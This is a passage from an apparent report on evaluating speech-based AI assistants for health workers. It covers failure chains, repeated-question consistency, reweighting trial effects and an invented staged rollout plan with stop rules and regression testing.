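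Pant and colleagues want three kinds of results for each system. Component results, such as word error rate, help engineers find faults. Workflow results show whether users finished the task, how often they had to repeat themselves and how often the system declined to answer. The third kind shows how much the results worsen with background noise, a cheaper phone, a weak connection or a speaker who mixes languages. Developers would report the figures for good, difficult and severe conditions on a one-page card. They would also list the result for the worst-served group, the cheapest phone they tested and a recommendation such as "pilot only."

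The card would help a ministry choose between two products. But Pant and colleagues, who work at Wadhwani AI Global, have not yet tested the framework in field pilots. They also don't define how much noise counts as severe, so a developer could produce a flattering card by choosing mild conditions. A buyer should set the test conditions using measurements from its own sites.

### Where requests are lost

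Consider a health worker who asks a voice assistant for advice. Suppose that 80 percent of requests connect, the system transcribes 90 percent of those correctly, 90 percent of the correct transcripts get a correct answer, and workers act on 50 percent of the correct answers:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.32

Only 32 percent of requests lead to the right action. A better model that raises answer accuracy to 99 percent brings the total to just 36 percent:

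0.80 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.36

If workers acted on 60 percent of the original model's correct answers, they would act on a correct answer in 39 percent of cases, more than a perfect model could achieve alone.

Each percentage counts only the requests that succeeded at the previous step. If the team measures each step on a separate sample, it has to assume that failures at different steps are unrelated. But a weak signal may drop the same calls that it would otherwise have garbled, in which case more than 32 percent succeed. Either way, the team also assumes that nobody tries again after a failure, that a faulty transcript never gets a useful answer, and that better answers don't make workers more willing to follow them. The last assumption is probably wrong over several months.

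The model's accuracy matters much more for safety. If workers act on wrong answers as often as on right ones, 3.6 percent of all requests lead a worker to act on a wrong answer. The more accurate model cuts this to about 0.4 percent. A team should therefore calculate the share of requests that end in harm separately from the share that succeed.

### The same question, asked again

A language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so an ordinary benchmark that asks each question once can't tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. Each of 18 models tried every question six times.

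For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six would all be correct. If a model was right c times out of six, the chance is:

(ways to choose 4 of the c correct tries) / (ways to choose 4 of all 6 tries)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has an ordinary score of 83 percent. If four of those six tries are picked at random, the chance that all four are correct is only 33 percent, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

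The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average on the 16-try test was 85.8 percent. Small differences between models also grew. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.8 and 95.6 percent on a single try, but 92.4 and 80.5 percent on the 16-try test. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right, which are easy to miss when each question is asked only once.

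Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures do not measure how often a model would fail in a clinic. One health worker would not ask the same question 16 times, but 500 workers might each ask about the same symptom. If the model is right 97 percent of the time, about 15 of them would get a wrong answer.

A voice assistant also has to reply within seconds, which limits how much the model can reason first. Reducing the amount of reasoning before each answer lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score from 80.5 to 63.1 percent but barely changed Gemini 4 Neon's. An evaluator therefore has to test consistency at the reasoning setting that users will get.

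### Applying a trial result to other users

Even a well-run trial gives an answer only for its own mix of participants. Suppose a tool has an effect of 0.30 SD for people who are used to smartphones and 0.05 SD for everyone else. If 70 percent of the trial's participants are experienced, the trial finds:

0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.225 SD

In a district where only 20 percent of users are experienced, the expected effect is less than half as large:

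0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10 SD

Medical researchers make similar adjustments for many characteristics at once. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes an American HIV trial in which a drug combination raised two-year survival without a serious event by 13 percentage points. When statisticians adjusted the result to match the wider population of patients, the gain fell to 10 points.

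The adjustment is valid only if the trial included enough people of every relevant kind and the researchers measured every important factor that changes the effect and differs between the trial and the district. They can check the first condition but not the second. For example, experienced users in the trial may also have had better phones or more schooling, which could be the real reason they benefited. The effect itself may also differ in the new place because people there receive different care, according to *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026). If the district's clinics have run out of medicine, the effect may be zero for both groups, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

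The new estimate is also less precise. In a trial of 1,000 people, with half of each group receiving the tool, the standard error is about 0.06 SD for the original result and 0.09 SD for the reweighted one. The error grows because the reweighted result depends mostly on the 300 inexperienced participants. An effect of 0.10 SD could then not be distinguished from zero. For this reason, the British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to recruit extra people from small but important groups.

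### A plan for a speech assistant

The tool and all the numbers in the following plan are invented. A state has 1,200 health workers attached to 120 rural health centers. They visit families, treat minor illnesses and refer serious cases to a clinic. An AI assistant would let a worker describe a sick child aloud and hear advice on treatment and referral. Workers now phone a nurse, who doesn't always answer. A quarter of the workers speak a minority language.

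**Site survey.** Over one month, evaluators visit 24 centers, half of them chosen at random from those with the worst mobile coverage. They record which phones the workers own, how often the batteries run out and how noisy the homes are. They also time real uploads, which would have revealed the delays in the Thai eye clinics. Then they trace 50 recent referrals to find out how many children reached a clinic and received medicine. If most did not, the state should repair the referral system before it buys an assistant. Finally, they ask nurses, workers and officials to imagine that the project has failed and explain why, which the British guidance calls a "pre-mortem."

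**Sampling.** The evaluators pick 120 workers at random from the payroll, since volunteers would probably be more enthusiastic and better with phones. They include workers without a smartphone, because Togo's test of its poverty model left out people without phones. Half the sample speaks the minority language, twice its share of the workforce. With patients' consent, each worker records five real questions, giving 300 in each language. If the assistant answers 90 percent of them correctly, the margin of error is at least 3 percentage points for each language. The evaluators withhold a third of the recordings from the developers, so the developers can't adjust the system to fit them.

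Clinicians also write 300 cases with a danger sign, such as convulsions, where the only acceptable answer is to refer the child at once. If the assistant gets all 300 right, its true miss rate on similar cases is probably below 1 percent.

**Stress tests.** The team first runs the questions in a quiet room with a good connection, then repeats them under conditions from the survey.

| Condition | Test |
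|---|---|
| Noise | Add the sound of rain on a metal roof and a crying child |
| Cheap phones | Record the same speakers on the two cheapest phones in use |
| Weak connection | Slow the signal to the level at the worst center, and cut it halfway through a request |
| Mixed languages | Ask questions that switch language in the middle of a sentence |
| Repetition | Ask each danger-sign question ten times, then in three other wordings |

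For each condition, the team reports the share of questions answered correctly, the result for the worse-served language, and the waiting time that only 1 request in 20 exceeds. When the sound is too poor, the assistant should ask the worker to repeat herself. This test is meant to catch the fault found in the cervical screening device in Uganda, which gave a result even for unusable photographs.

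During the **silent run**, workers at 20 centers put their questions to the assistant for six weeks but don't hear its answers, and they phone the nurse as usual. Hospitals already test some AI this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service that analyzed real X-rays without showing clinicians the results. Its operators used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. Reviewers should check the speech assistant's answers the same day, because they may find that a worker missed a danger sign and needs a call.

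Silent running tests the system on real cases without putting patients at risk, but it can't show whether workers would follow the advice. They may also ask fewer and shorter questions when they get nothing back. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, notes that there is no formal guidance on running such tests.

**Staged release.** Ten of the 20 centers then get the spoken answers for two months, while a nurse reviews every exchange the same day and phones the worker if the advice was wrong. For the next two months, all 20 centers use the assistant without project staff on site. In Rajasthan, use of the tutoring software halved when schools lost their full-time assistants, so the state needs to see what happens without on-site staff before it pays for a trial. The evaluators also sit in on home visits and count how often workers use the assistant, how often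 they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

**Outcome trial.** The state can't install the assistant in all 100 remaining centers at once, so it draws lots to decide which 50 get it now and which 50 get it a year later. Surveyors who don't know which centers have it visit households and find 40 children per center who recently had a danger sign. The main outcome is the share who received treatment within a day. Deaths would be a better measure but are too rare, as Penda's trial showed. The evaluators survey households rather than rely on the assistant's records because the assistant may change which children the workers write down.

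Suppose 40 percent of these children now get prompt treatment. If the results of children from the same center have a correlation of 0.05, the trial could reliably detect a rise of about 7.5 percentage points. The earlier chain helps check whether a rise that large is realistic. If workers consult the assistant for half of the children and 32 percent of requests lead to the right action, it can affect 16 percent of children. About 40 percent of these would have got prompt treatment anyway, so the rise could be at most about 10 points. If the staged release shows that workers consult it for only about a third of children, the limit falls to about 6 points, which is too small for the trial to detect reliably. The state should then increase use of the assistant or enlarge the trial before starting.

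Before the trial, the evaluators record each worker's experience with smartphones and skill at recognizing danger signs. They plan to report results separately for stronger and weaker workers, because the business chatbot in Kenya hurt weaker businesses even though its average effect was near zero. The evaluators also ask the comparison workers whether they use other chatbots. The developers either keep the assistant unchanged for the year or label every version, so that the evaluators know which one each worker had.

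Pant and colleagues recommend that developers publish the conditions for switching a system off, but give no numbers. For this assistant, one rule could be to pause it immediately and investigate after any serious harm that follows wrong advice. A second could use a weekly review of 200 randomly chosen answers. If the state is willing to accept an unsafe answer 1 percent of the time, it should expect about two in each review. At that rate, stopping at six gives a 57 percent chance of at least one false alarm over a year, while stopping at eight reduces the chance to about 5 percent. If the true rate rose to 4 percent, a limit of eight would still trigger in more than half of weeks.

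A sample with a known number of requests is better than a tally of complaints. A district that reports 12 errors in 6,000 requests has half the error rate of one that reports 4 in 1,000, but it would look worse if only the errors were counted. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, find the same problem in crash reports for self-driving cars, where companies also differ in how much they learn about each crash.

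The rules are useful only if somebody will enforce them. Supervisors in Udaipur excused nurses' absences because enforcing the fines made trouble for the supervisors themselves. The decision to stop using the assistant should therefore belong to someone who neither built it nor promised it to voters. The nurse phone line also has to stay open so that workers still have help if the assistant is switched off. The contract should also require that all results be published. Eticas delivered its child-welfare audit in 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

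**Re-testing.** The team keeps a fixed set of recordings and cases that covers the main tasks and every serious failure so far. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a set automatically whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change. Some changes require testing beyond this set.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
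| New speech model | All recordings, in both languages and with noise |
| New language model or instructions | Danger-sign cases, repetition test and a short silent run |
| New treatment guidelines | Questions that the guidelines affect |
| New phones or network | Connection and speech tests on the new equipment |
| Less support, or a new referral policy | Observation of home visits and tracing of referrals |
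| New district or language | Site survey, sampling and stress tests, then reweighting or a new trial |

The team also needs to run the fixed set every week, even when nothing appears to have changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes how companies can alter a safety filter, or the rule that decides which model answers a request, without telling users. The model may keep the same name.

### Cost, delay and changing models

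This plan would be too expensive for many small organizations, mainly because surveyors have to find 4,000 children for the outcome trial. Much of the rest is fairly cheap. The teams that Fuletra and You interviewed called expert review slow and costly but unavoidable for medical and legal tools. Here, at two minutes per answer, the weekly review takes a nurse about seven hours, and the recordings can be reused for years. The Agency Fund and IDinsight have built a platform, Evidential, that runs A/B tests without a dedicated data science team, according to the Center for Global Development. A charity with a few hundred users should not attempt an outcome trial. It could do the survey, the stress tests and the silent run, and rely on a trial of a similar tool elsewhere, reweighted for its own users. A state that plans to pay for 1,200 workers has much more at stake, as do its funders.

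Delay is a more serious objection, because children will fall ill while the evaluators work. In this plan, the first workers hear answers about five months after the survey begins, and half of the remaining centers wait another year for the trial. Some of that wait is unavoidable, since no state can train everyone at once. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that releasing a high-stakes system to find out whether it is safe only shifts the consequences of the uncertainty, in this case to the patients. But the right amount of caution depends on what workers have now. If the nurse almost never answers the phone, even an imperfect assistant could be an improvement, and the state could shorten the silent run and the early stages while keeping the danger-sign tests.

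The hardest objection is that the model will change before the trial ends. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions 12 to 18 months after general release, which leaves little room for a year-long trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general.

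An update makes only some of the evidence out of date. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends repeating only the tests whose subject or assumptions have changed. A new language model does not change the 80 percent of requests that connect or the 90 percent with a correct transcript. The team does have to measure answer accuracy again, which takes days, and observe whether workers still follow the advice, which takes weeks. If both are at least as good as before and the kind of advice is the same, the old trial is still a reasonable guide. If the new model gives longer answers, handles new diseases or talks to families directly, workers and patients may behave differently, and only a new trial can show the effect. If a provider replaces its model too often for anyone to complete even the safety tests, the state should choose another provider or a model it can run itself.
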